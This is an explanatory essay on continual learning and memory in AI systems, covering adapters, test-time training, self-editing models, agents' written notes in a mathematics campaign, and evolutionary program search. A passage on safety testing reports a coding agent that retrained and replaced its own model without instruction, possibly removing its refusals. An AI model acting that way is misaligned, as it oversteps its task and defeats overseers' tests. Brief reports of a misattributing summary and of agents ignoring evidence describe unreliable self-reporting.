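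Most of these systems change only a small part of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition called an adapter. If W is the table of weights in one layer, LoRA replaces it with

W′ = W + α · B · A

where B is a tall, thin table, A is a short, wide one, and α sets the size of the change. A table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they hold only 64,000. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook. Anyone can remove it and get the original model back.

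### Practising on easier versions of one problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its network, which reads what a proof has established and what remains to be shown. The network suggests next steps and estimates how many more the proof needs. A search program tries the promising steps in Lean.

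In its main training, AlphaProof attempted about 80 million problems, which a language model had translated into Lean from about a million in ordinary language. Many translations were probably wrong, since the final translator got only 60% of a sample of Olympiad problems right on the first try. This did little harm, because Lean can still check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated problem. The network trained only on successful proofs and disproofs, although the training program also counted failed attempts and gave harder problems more time.

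When AlphaProof can't solve a problem, it can train a second time on that problem alone. A Gemini model writes variants of the problem, including special cases, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogies. If the original problem is a statement about every whole number n, a variant might assume that n is even or ask for a weaker bound. The Gemini model then writes variants of the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network trains on these and on the original problem. Each proof it finds changes its weights, and training stops when it proves the original problem.

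AlphaProof used this method to solve three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each problem took AlphaProof two to three days. It failed on both combinatorics problems.

On a larger set of past Olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7% with 12 hours of search, and 58.3% with 500 chip-days of training per problem. These percentages don't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of more computation, because the training used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search. Increasing search 360-fold, from two minutes to 12 hours, added 10.5 percentage points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate had held, a thousand times more search would have solved about 56%. The trend may well have flattened, though, and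 Hubert and colleagues report that training often reached proofs that more search could not.

### Training for a single record

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving the frozen model as many attempts as the trained one at each of the main problems. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on one problem for 50 steps. In each step, the model writes 512 solutions, a program scores them, and training updates a LoRA adapter once. A run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500.

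Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution. TTT-Discover therefore raises a different quantity:

J = log E[e^(βR)]

Here R is the reward for an attempt, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how much the highest rewards dominate. Suppose one version of the model always scores 5, while a second scores 10 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 5 compared with 1, but with β = 1 its J is 5 and the second's is about 7.7, so training favours the second. A large β makes early training unstable and a small β makes later progress stall, so the program keeps adjusting it.

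TTT-Discover also stores earlier solutions and builds on them. It chooses the next starting solution s by the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward that any attempt starting from s has reached, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank high in the store. n(s) is the number of times the program has built on s or its descendants, T is the total number of such expansions, and c sets the weight of exploration. The program therefore eventually returns to good solutions that it has neglected.

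Most of the problems came from mathematics and programming contests. Erdős's minimum overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that, when each member of the second is subtracted from each member of the first, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the groups {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce each difference only once, whereas {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce −2 twice. The two autocorrelation problems concern how a function overlaps with a mirrored copy of itself. TriMul is a calculation inside the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and contestants had to make it run as fast as possible on a graphics chip. The last problem was to remove measurement noise from data on gene activity in single cells.

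| Problem | Better | Best earlier result | Frozen model, 25,600 attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul on an H100 chip, microseconds | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
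| Fishing-net contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest | Higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from blood-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

METR counts these as advances on five problems, which is right if the two contests count as one. TTT-Discover fell just short on the second autocorrelation inequality, equalled the best known results for packing circles into a square, and did not significantly beat the best human program for a second chip calculation. The gains also vary a lot in size. The winning margin in the fishing-net contest was about 0.01%, and the system started from another AI system's fifth-placed program. The frozen model had already beaten the old record on Erdős's problem, so training was not necessary to beat it.

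The researchers also took the method apart, using TriMul and timing the programs themselves:

| Builds on stored solutions | Trains the weights | Best time, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,352 |
| No | Yes | 5,274 |
| Yes | No | 2,061 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,203 |

Training without stored solutions achieved almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from storing solutions, but only the combination beat the best human time of 1,371. So on this problem, beating that time required carrying partial progress forward in both the programs and the weights. This is only one problem, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues accept that more tuning might have improved the partial versions. Even so, it is some of the most direct evidence available on whether learning in the weights adds anything to a good record of past work.

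The learning is meant to last only until the model produces one record solution, and the method isn't designed to carry the model's skill over to the next problem. Wiles also adapted himself to a single problem, over seven years, but he and other mathematicians kept the techniques afterwards.

Because TTT-Discover is cheap and its code is public, METR expected it to speed up progress on optimization records in general, and calls it "somewhat of a puzzle" that this hasn't happened. One possible reason is that the method needs a score that can improve by small amounts. The record for the theoretical speed of matrix multiplication is out of its reach because that record advances only through proofs, which are either right or wrong. But this reason doesn't cover another of METR's records, the time it takes to train a small language model, which seems ideal for the method.

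### Models that write their own training text

Fine-tuning on a page often teaches a model little beyond the page's wording, as Lampinen's experiments showed. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, a system that trains a model to write better training material for itself. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a set of conclusions from it (a "self-edit"), and fine-tunes a LoRA adapter on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage. In the outer loop, the system picks the self-edit that improved the answers most and trains the model to write more like it.

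If a passage describes a treaty signed in 1648 that ended a thirty-year war, a useful self-edit might add that the war began around 1618. The passage implies this date but doesn't give the model practice producing it.

Zweiger and colleagues used a model with 7 billion weights, which answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Adding conclusions it wrote before any outer-loop training raised this to 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0%. Training on conclusions written by the much larger GPT-4.1 gave 46.3%. The model's own conclusions drew only on the passage and its existing weights, so working through the material helped it learn.

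SEAL can also choose how to train. On eight small visual puzzles, the model selected variations of the examples, such as rotations, and settings such as the size of the training steps. Its choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop had trained it to choose. The researchers had picked puzzles that they knew the right training could solve, so the result is evidence that the model can learn to choose well among training options, but it doesn't show how well the model would do on such puzzles in general.

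### A document turned into a weight change

Fine-tuning separately on every document is slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a document and produce an adapter in one pass. With this adapter, the language model can answer questions about the document without having it in context.

To train this network, they compared two versions of the language model. One had the document c in its context. The other had the adapter instead. Training reduced

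KL( p(y | x, c) ‖ p′(y | x) )

where x is a question, y is an answer, p gives the probabilities from the model that can see the document, and p′ gives those from the model with the adapter. KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they agree.

On one test with long documents, Charakorn and colleagues' method made the adapter in 0.2 seconds, and the model kept about 86% of the score it had with the document in view. Conventional training on 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes per document, and the model kept 75%. With Charakorn and colleagues' method, the model kept about 66% on DROP, a test that requires steps such as counting and adding up facts from a passage.

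Doc-to-LoRA is a fast way to store in an adapter what a model can already get from its context. The adapter is trained to match the same model reading the document, so if that model misunderstands a textbook, the adapter will learn to reproduce the misunderstanding. When a commenter cited Doc-to-LoRA to Steven Byrnes as a sign of rapid progress, Byrnes replied that the ideas were cool but weren't what he means by real continual learning.

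### Memories that change as the model reads

Other researchers build the weight change into the model's architecture. *Titans* (2025) combines attention over a short stretch of text with a memory network whose weights change as it reads. The size of each change depends on surprise, measured by the slope of the memory's error on the new input, so text that the memory already predicts well hardly changes it. The researchers report that the design works on inputs of more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the original results were difficult to reproduce because the paper came without code and left several design choices open.

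*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which the model keeps predicting the next token and updating its weights as it reads, much as it did in training. Earlier training also prepares the starting weights to make these updates useful. With 128,000 tokens of context, the model runs 2.7 times as fast as a standard transformer. *Nested Learning* (2025) generalises the idea to a model whose parts learn at different rates, so that some can adapt to the current text while others change slowly.

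These designs blur the distinction between context and weights, but they usually don't carry what they learn from one session to the next. *ATLAS* (2025), which describes another such memory, uses the term "test time memorization" because typically no lasting skill remains once the system clears the memory. These designs are therefore closer to Amodei's longer contexts than to the years of learning that Byrnes has in mind. They also have only the text to check what they learn against, so a memory that learns by predicting what comes next will store a false lemma as readily as a true one.

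### What companies use, and what happens to safety tests

Some newer work tries to make models keep what they learn during use. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes extracting general lessons from records of a model's work with users, then training those lessons into the weights. In November 2026, a team led by Jiajun Fan reported that a 27-billion-weight model could edit its own weights directly. According to *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026), the model examined its own answers to mathematics problems and found an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that ran out of tokens. It weakened that pattern, and its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, thinks people may come to see the team's paper as a major turning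 point. Judging by the mathematics example, though, the model corrected a bad habit and made better use of mathematics it already knew.

Large companies still mostly separate learning from use, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes. Google lets customers train LoRA adapters for its Gemini models, and OpenAI and Anthropic probably use similar tools, according to Transformer, but a customer has to start that training deliberately. OpenAI replaced the model in its Navier-Stokes run with a newer one partway through, which is different from having a model learn as it works.

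Safety tests depend on that separation. If 10,000 copies of a model each learned from a different user, a test result would apply only to the model they all started from. Testers could recheck each copy after every update, which is practical for one update a month but hardly for one per token. Updates can also happen without anyone intending them. In experiments described in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent on a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced its own model without being told to, and such retraining could remove a model's learned refusals. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that much research on keeping AI under control assumes frozen weights.

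### Forgetting, narrowing and weak judges

Forgetting is the best-known technical obstacle. Zweiger and colleagues trained SEAL on a series of passages, one at a time, and retested it on the earlier ones. Its scores on those declined gradually but did not collapse. SEAL had no special protection against forgetting, so a model with such protection might forget less. SEAL also answered fewer questions correctly after training on 200 passages at once (43.8%) than after training on one (47.0%).

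*Nested Learning* treats forgetting as a natural result of compression, since a network with limited capacity must lose some old information to store new information. The usual remedy is to mix old material with the new. In AlphaProof's main training, one example in ten came from proofs that people had written. But *Prosaic Continual Learning* (also titled *When Memories Get Good*) says that attempts to update weights during use still usually end in forgetting or in very small changes. SEAL's results fit that description, which also explains why the essay favors notes.

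Adapters avoid much of this problem because the original weights stay intact. A company can use a separate adapter for each document or problem and remove it afterwards. But what the model learns then stays split across separate adapters. Transformer reports that LoRA works for small updates but not for larger ones.

Training can also make a model's attempts too similar. Training makes an approach more likely once it earns a good reward, and alternatives that start badly may disappear before they can improve. This resembles a fixation that starting a new session can't undo. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained for the average reward on TriMul, their best time was 1,986 microseconds, compared with 1,203 with their own objective. They say that lack of exploration was a bigger problem in early experiments on other tasks. A later project, *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026),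 trains five adapters together to test whether keeping them different leads to better solutions.

A weak judge is another problem, because training will exploit whatever the judge overlooks. The TriMul program saved time partly by storing numbers with less precision. The contest rules allowed this, but the organisers warned that it could make calculations unstable in full-scale use. The biologist Eric Sun cautioned that better scores at removing noise from cell data may not lead to better biology. Both cases had a fairly good automatic judge. Zweiger and colleagues argue that when a model judges its own work, its current ability to evaluate limits how far it can improve. SEAL avoided this by using questions that came with reference answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in view, but if it misunderstood the passage,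 the error could affect both its training material and the questions used to test it.

The money and computing time these methods need matter more for everyday learning than for discovery. Five hundred dollars is little to spend on a record that experts have failed to reach, and even hundreds of chip-days may be worth it for a famous theorem. But each self-edit in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. Training a small model for two rounds on 50 short passages, with five self-edits per passage, requires 500 evaluations, or four to six hours if the system runs them one at a time.

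### Whether a closed group can teach itself new concepts

Byrnes accepts that a system that trains on its own output would count as real continual learning, because code would be changing its weights. But he doubts it would get far, because he thinks a closed group of language models can't invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. When a commenter cited a recent success that seemed to resemble the way human mathematics progresses, Byrnes objected that the system had relied on the proof checker Lean to verify its proofs, whereas people did mathematics for thousands of years without one, but he left the question open.

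The evidence so far supports a weaker version of his doubt. AlphaProof shows that a network can improve for a long time by training on its own proofs when they are checked reliably. But Hubert and colleagues say that it works within a fixed library of mathematical concepts, and that research would require it to keep adding new ones. TTT-Discover came a little closer to this. On the first autocorrelation inequality, the key step was to concentrate on the few constraints that were nearly violated and ignore the rest. Nobody suggested this during the run, and training presumably made the model more likely to use it. The method is useful for this problem, but specialists in optimization would find it familiar.

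SEAL's results are mildly encouraging, since a model learned more from a passage by first working out what followed from it. But the researchers chose passages the model could already understand in context, so they didn't test the distant subjects Byrnes is talking about. Doc-to-LoRA's weakness is that it divides a long document into chunks and turns each into weight changes independently. If chapter two of a textbook depends on a concept from chapter one, the system processes chapter two without having learned chapter one.

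A closed group of models mainly lacks a way to judge concepts, since Lean checks only proofs. But a good definition should shorten many proofs or make it possible to solve problems that were too hard before, and a computer can measure both effects. Researchers could let one group of models add definitions to a small library and train on the proofs it finds with them. A second group could have the same amount of training but be unable to add definitions, and a third could keep its definitions as notes, with its weights frozen. Researchers could then compare how well the groups solve problems set aside for testing. Lean would still check the proofs, but nobody would tell the models which definitions to make.

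## Written memory across sessions

Most agents carry work from one session to the next in written notes, with no change to their weights. How much carries over depends on what the agent writes down and whether the next reader acts on the notes.

### Files, ledgers, summaries and briefs

The simplest written memory is a file. An agent saves its programs, results and half-finished proofs to disk for a later session to open. Files preserve exact details, but they leave out whatever the agent thought and didn't write. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* documents a Claude agent that spent three and a half hours on a problem in number theory in August 2026. Its instructions were to put all substantive reasoning into files, yet the saved record contains none of its private thinking, including any from a 32-minute silence near the start. Its main idea appears, already worked out, after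 another 37 minutes in which it wrote almost nothing. A later session could read that idea but wouldn't know which alternatives the agent had rejected.

A ledger lists the ideas earlier agents tried, with a verdict on each. It is short enough to read at the start of every session and helps the next agent avoid repeating those attempts. But a short verdict usually omits how far an idea got before it failed, and Wiles needed to know that when he returned to his abandoned method.

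A model writing an automatic summary must choose what to keep before it knows what will matter, as Patel found with Claude Code. In *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrote a page of notes after each attempt at a programming problem. After 50 attempts, the notes averaged 4.9 kilobytes per problem, compared with 543 kilobytes for the full log of programs and results.

An agent can also launch a sub-agent and send it a written brief. Willison quotes Anthropic's advice that each sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. The sub-agent has no other information about the project, so it lacks whatever the writer left out as irrelevant. The brief also passes on any mistaken expectations the writer had.

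### 106 old ideas and 60 new agents

All of these except the automatic summary played a visible part in Anthropic's August 2026 campaign on the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers thin out along the number line. The function has infinitely many zeros (inputs that make it equal zero) in a vertical strip of the complex plane. The Riemann hypothesis states that all of these zeros lie on the critical line, which runs up the middle of the strip. Before the proof of November 2026, mathematicians could only show that a certain share of the zeros lie on the line. This share is the fraction of zeros up to a given height that are on the line, in the limit as the height grows.

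The proven minimum proportion of zeros on the line was 41.6% when Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%. The November proof has since raised it to 100%, but the August campaign is still worth studying because its logs are unusually full.

Anthropic's *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's account, written from those logs without human editing. Two Anthropic mathematicians checked the paper that came out of the campaign, and Claude and a third employee produced a proof in Lean. The theorem is therefore secure, but the account of its discovery depends on how well Claude read the logs.

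In the first of two sessions, about a thousand short-lived agents tried 650 ideas for proving the Riemann hypothesis, and none worked. That session left a ledger of 106 ideas that had passed the session's own tests, each with a paragraph on what had survived. The second session began about ten days later as a new conversation between one person and a copy of Claude acting as coordinator. The person's messages were mostly brief encouragement. This session ran for 54 hours over three calendar days.

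The coordinator did almost no mathematics itself. It launched 60 sub-agents, and 58 of them ran. Each sub-agent saw only its brief and the files it was told to read. When one finished, the coordinator read its final message but rarely its files.

The coordinator first read the ledger's one-line statement of each of the 106 ideas and judged every one to be a known theorem reworded, a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a finite numerical check, or a near-tautology. After that, it used the ledger only as a list of ideas that sub-agents should not repeat. The first waves of new attempts also failed, and by the coordinator's account they all ran into the same obstacle.

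### An obstruction that became a method

The coordinator gave the most ambitious task to R4, one of the later sub-agents. It asked R4 to construct a mathematical object whose existence would imply the Riemann hypothesis, and expected the most useful result to be finding exactly where the attempt failed. R4 found this within half an hour. The construction would work only if a certain quantity, computed from the primes, behaved as a true count and so never went negative in the relevant sense, and proving this is as hard as proving the hypothesis.

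R4 then measured the problem and found that the quantity was negative on roughly a fifth to two fifths of the line in the ranges R4 tried. A matrix built from the quantity had between 33 and 153 negative eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches its input along a special direction, and a negative one also reverses the direction.) The coordinator reported this to the person as bad news and did nothing with the result for 12 hours.

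When the person asked for more ideas, the coordinator proposed seven, one of which was to make use of R4's obstruction. The idea drew on a theorem of Pontryagin, in which the number of negative directions in a space limits how many eigenvalues of certain operators can lie off the real axis. If the primes limited the number of negative directions, they might also limit the number of zeros off the critical line. The coordinator put this idea into a brief for a new sub-agent, E2, and told it to read R4's report, notes and code.

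E2 read the inherited files in seven minutes. It later concluded that R4 had studied the wrong matrix, and that the right one had no negative eigenvalues in any range it could compute. The coordinator's plan therefore gave no useful bound. About an hour and a half after writing this down, E2 reversed the plan and counted positive eigenvalues instead.

Suppose a stretch of the strip contains N zeros, with a distinct zeros on the line and b distinct pairs off it. Zeros off the line always come in pairs, one on each side at the same height. In E2's matrix, a zero on the line adds at most one positive eigenvalue, and so does a whole pair off the line. The primes give the sum of the eigenvalues, which is about N in suitable units, and the sum of their squares, which can be brought close to 4N/3. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then shows that the number of positive eigenvalues is at least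 the square of the first sum divided by the second, or 3N/4. This gives two conditions:

a + b ≥ 3N/4

a + 2b ≤ N

Doubling the first and subtracting the second gives a ≥ N/2, so at least half of the zeros lie on the line. This already beat the record.

The coordinator's first reaction to the result was "my prior is that it's wrong". It launched three referees to attack separate parts of the argument, and withheld memory by forbidding them to read one another's work, so that one referee's mistake would not mislead the others. The referees found a false assumption in the write-up and a way to do without it, and the result held up.

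### Two thirds, and a run that died

The coordinator then asked another sub-agent, E2-pairs, to raise the share to two thirds. It explained that E2's argument had lost information by using Cauchy–Schwarz, which allows every positive eigenvalue to equal 4/3 even though zeros come in whole numbers. The coordinator doubted that E2-pairs could use this fact directly, and recommended looking at sums of higher powers of the eigenvalues.

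E2-pairs spent an hour on numerical experiments that contradicted this forecast. In every small case it tried, the arrangement with the smallest sum of squares gave each zero on the line an eigenvalue of 1 and each pair off the line an eigenvalue of 2. If that is the worst case, then

a + 2b = N

a + 4b = 4N/3

so b = N/6 and a = 2N/3. The agent needed an inequality showing that no other arrangement could do worse. A little over three hours after its launch, it wrote a general lemma about matrices to disk, with a five-line proof.

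Four minutes later a server error stopped the run mid-sentence, before E2-pairs had written anything about applying the lemma to the zeros. The coordinator looked through the stopped agent's directory, recognised what the lemma was for, and checked the proof line by line. Within seven minutes it resumed the agent with a checklist for the application. The agent reached two thirds in 11 minutes and found a simpler argument than the one on the checklist. Another sub-agent worked out a better choice of test functions, which raised the final figure to 67.2%.

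The file saved the result, but this was an easy test of notes. The coordinator messaged the existing agent instead of launching a new one, so the agent probably still had much of its earlier conversation. A referee called Y provides better evidence. It received only the statement of the lemma and found its own proof in under two minutes. E2-pairs had taken three hours to work out which statement to prove, but it could pass that knowledge on in a few lines.

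### How much the notes carried

R4 and E2 shared no context, so the campaign clearly shows written notes carrying a partial idea from one agent to another. E2 even understood R4's work well enough to reject R4's interpretation. But R4's files went unused for 12 hours, until the coordinator, which had learned of the obstruction in its own continuing conversation, saw a use for it. The files then supplied details missing from that conversation. Without such a reader, an archive might have preserved the obstruction without it ever being used.

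The first session is the counterexample. Although it produced 650 ideas and used about a thousand agents, nothing in either argument came from its output, by Anthropic's account. However, several one-line claims in the ledger described the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the signs of eigenvalues, and it is impossible to tell from the logs whether reading them helped the coordinator reinterpret R4's result.

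The difference may have arisen because R4 recorded where its construction broke and by how much, while a verdict such as "equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis" gives the next reader nothing to build on. The old ideas may also have been worse. Without a similar campaign that lacked the do-not-repeat list, it is also hard to say how much time the list saved.

Much of the agents' memory was in their weights. The coordinator recalled Pontryagin's theory without looking it up, and E2, working without network access, cited papers from memory. According to Anthropic, the result combines recent work by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a 2000 paper by Bombieri. The agents could read one another's notes easily because they already knew the mathematics. Byrnes's argument is about notes on concepts the reader doesn't have, and this campaign did not test that case.

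The coordinator's summaries also contained errors. The coordinator credited a fourth referee, D, with repairing E2's write-up, and the draft paper repeated this. The logs show that referee A proposed the repair and D made it rigorous. The mistake did not affect the mathematics, but it shows how a summary can change the record. Anyone who read only the later summaries would have had no reason to doubt that the repair was D's.

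### Agents that ignore their own evidence

Good notes are of little use to an agent that doesn't revise its beliefs in response to evidence. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains, from simulating molecules to identifying the ions in an unknown solution. They labelled the steps in a sample of the runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, revisions and so on. The sample contained 619 runs, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* The agent ignored evidence at least once in 68% of these runs, and it revised a belief because evidence had contradicted it in only 26%.

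Ríos-García and colleagues also tested a very detailed form of memory. Before a new attempt, they put actual steps from an earlier run into the agent's context, including its reasoning, tool use and results. On routine tasks, such as building a model to predict a material's properties, one or two steps from a successful run improved performance. On harder tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agent improved only when it received nearly all of a successful run. Steps from failed runs made little difference. If this holds generally, records of failures will help agents less than they help people.

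The models in that study were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, which may have introduced errors. E2 and E2-pairs, by contrast, both abandoned the direction in their briefs when their own calculations contradicted it. But the weakness has not disappeared. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) removed the evidence for the correct answer from data-analysis tasks and reran the agents. The Claude agents noticed that something was missing but often gave the original answer anyway, and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. They also often kept their answers when the evidence was reversed.

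A more structured ledger may help. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent recorded each hypothesis with a probability and had to reach a verdict on it. It generated 10 to 20 hypotheses on each of three tasks and resolved them all. In all three, evidence moved some hypotheses from likely to unlikely and others from unlikely to likely. Three tasks are too few to show that the ledger caused this, but a ledger does make ignored results easy to spot.

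Summarising can also lose evidence. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, a system that the British research agency ARIA built to study virtual worlds with invented scientific laws. One part of Albert proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiments. When the log gets close to filling the context window, a part called the Chronicler compresses older entries into a technical summary. Because these roles are separate, Rowstron and Chadha can often trace a failure to bad hypotheses, poor choice of experiments, weak execution or information lost in summarising, but they don't report how often each occurs. With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world but no more than three of five in ecology, physics or genetics. Summarising may have contributed to those failures, though the results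 don't show how much.

### The same agent with and without memory

The clearest evidence comes from giving one agent the same tasks with and without memory, but such comparisons are easy to get wrong. *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026) reports that in all of the project's earlier tests, the system wrote memories but never read them, so both versions being compared were running without memory. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends adding a third version that reuses the raw record of earlier work, because otherwise nobody can tell whether summarizing that work helped or whether access to it was enough.

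Notes clearly help when a task depends on facts from an earlier session. On *AstroMemBench* (2026), a test for agents that operate spacecraft, starting a new session lowered an agent's score by 62 points. Mem0, an external memory system, reduced the loss to 12 points, and a system that searched earlier records reduced it to 29. These results concern facts an agent needs to continue a job, which are easier to write down than lessons about how to do research.

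Rowstron and Chadha tested lessons of that kind. They asked Albert to find the best mixture of 40 compounds in as few experiments as possible. In some versions, Albert could pass general advice from one run to the next, such as confirming a promising measurement before trusting it. Software removed specific recipes from that advice. Over 50 runs per version, they found "surprisingly little automatic benefit" from added memory or programming tools. The advice could also become outdated or narrow the search too early.

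*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested memory more broadly, using five agents that included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents built predictive models for series of three to five related problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while the other started afresh each time. The copies with memory led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with a substantial advantage, 7.6 points, and the two strongest agents did slightly worse with memory.

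Memory mostly helped the agents produce a first working solution sooner, and in some cases a better one. After Qin and colleagues adjusted for the time and quality of that first solution, no agent kept an advantage from memory. This suggests that the agents were reusing code and procedures and had not become better researchers. The result is also partly due to the short tasks, because an agent without memory can relearn half an hour's lessons fairly quickly. Forgetting an obstruction that took many hours to find would set an agent back more.

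Qin and colleagues also replaced the continuing session with written cards. Each card recorded a claim from earlier experiments, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence and the conditions under which it might fail. Agents received cards from related problems, cards from unrelated problems or no cards. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, related and unrelated cards improved the final results by about the same amount compared with no cards, so the specific lessons can't explain the gain. In one case, very detailed cards led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of model. This looks like the fixation in the incubation experiments, except that the notes caused it.

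Yuan and colleagues found a much larger benefit within a single problem. Their system starts each attempt with the latest program, its result and the page of notes. The model can also look up any earlier program or result in the log before it writes the next attempt. They tested versions of the system with parts of this memory removed on nine problems in mathematics, computer systems and planning, using DeepSeek V4 Flash for 30 attempts each. A score of 1 means the best result any version reached.

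| What the model could use | Average score | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and the full log, on request | 0.998 | $0.14 |
| The full log on request, without lasting notes | 0.979 | $0.14 |
| Every earlier attempt, all in the context | 0.949 | $0.32 |
| Notes and the best earlier attempt | 0.941 | $0.15 |
| Notes without the log | 0.906 | $0.15 |
| No memory | 0.873 | $0.12 |

Removing the log hurt performance nearly five times as much as removing the notes. On these problems, the notes were useful mainly as a guide to the exact record. Putting the whole record into the context cost more than twice as much and worked less well. Snorkel AI found that models did better with the original material in context than with a notepad, but the two results are compatible because neither of Snorkel's versions combined notes with a searchable log.

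In one longer run, the model had to place 13 points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three was as large as possible, relative to the region they covered. It scored 0.9452 on attempt 33, then failed to improve for 43 attempts. On attempt 77 it retrieved the program from attempt 33, kept its main steps and added two new ones, which raised the score slightly to 0.9473. The model could build on this earlier work because the log still held the working program.

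## Evolutionary program search with a stored population

Evolutionary program search keeps each program it has tried in a database, along with the program's score. A frozen language model writes variants of the better programs, and the system adds them to the database. In most of these systems, the model writes each variant in a single request without seeing its own earlier reasoning, so earlier attempts can influence later ones only through the database.

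### The loop

A person first supplies a description of the problem, a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and returns a score. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what happens next in Google DeepMind's system of that name:

1. The system picks a parent program from the database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
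2. It builds a prompt that shows these programs and their scores and asks for an improvement to the parent.
3. A language model writes a change, usually as a list of passages to replace.
4. The system applies the change to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluator runs the child and scores it. It can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them.
6. The child goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

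A database that favoured only the highest score would soon fill with near copies of one program. Many systems therefore split the population into islands, groups of programs that develop separately. *EvoMaestro* (2026) compares them to isolated habitats. The system in *EvoRank* (2026) starts with two islands and can grow to five if progress stalls. The islands occasionally exchange their best programs, and islands that have improved recently get more of the attempts.

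### One improvement over three generations

A small example is the cap set problem on the 27 points (x, y, z) whose coordinates are each 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a set of these points with no three on a line, and the goal is to find the largest one. A line may leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other. Three different points are on a line exactly when their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3.

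If the evaluator goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line, the evolving program only has to set the priorities.

1. The starting program gives every point the same priority, so the evaluator takes them in numerical order. It keeps the eight points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, for a score of 8.
2. The model changes the program to put points with z = x² first, counting in remainders after division by 3, so that 2² is 1. The score is 8 again, but one island keeps the program because it works differently.
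3. A later prompt shows this program as the parent, and the model adds the missing coordinate. Points with z = x² + y² now come first. There are nine of them, no three are on a line, and nine is the most possible in three dimensions.

The model that wrote the third program had no memory of writing the second. It only needed to see from the code that y was missing. An unfinished idea can pass from one request to another this way if the code shows the idea and the program stays in the population long enough for the system to pick it again.

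### From cap sets to matrix multiplication

In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points. The largest known cap set there had 496 points until 2023, when Google DeepMind's FunSearch found one with 512. Omar Fawzi explains in his lecture slides, *FunSearch* (2026), that the system evolved only a priority function, inside a fixed program much like the evaluator above. Mathematicians already knew how to build cap sets that grow like 2.217ⁿ as the number of dimensions n increases, and FunSearch also found a construction that grows like 2.220ⁿ.

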